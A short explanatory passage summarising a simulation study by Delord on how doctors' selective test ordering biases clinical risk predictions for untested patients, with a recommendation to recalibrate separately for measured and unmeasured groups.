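In simulations with 2,000 patients each, the average error was close to zero, however strong the selection, when doctors ordered the test only because of information already in the model. When they responded to signs of the disease that weren't in the model, the model without the test overestimated the risk for unmeasured patients by 5.25 points. Knowing those patients' true test values would have reduced the error only to 2.79 points, because the test is an imperfect measure of the illness that prompted it. Delord recommends recalibrating predictions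 separately for patients with and without the measurement, because a single correction for everyone can't remove an error that differs between the two groups.
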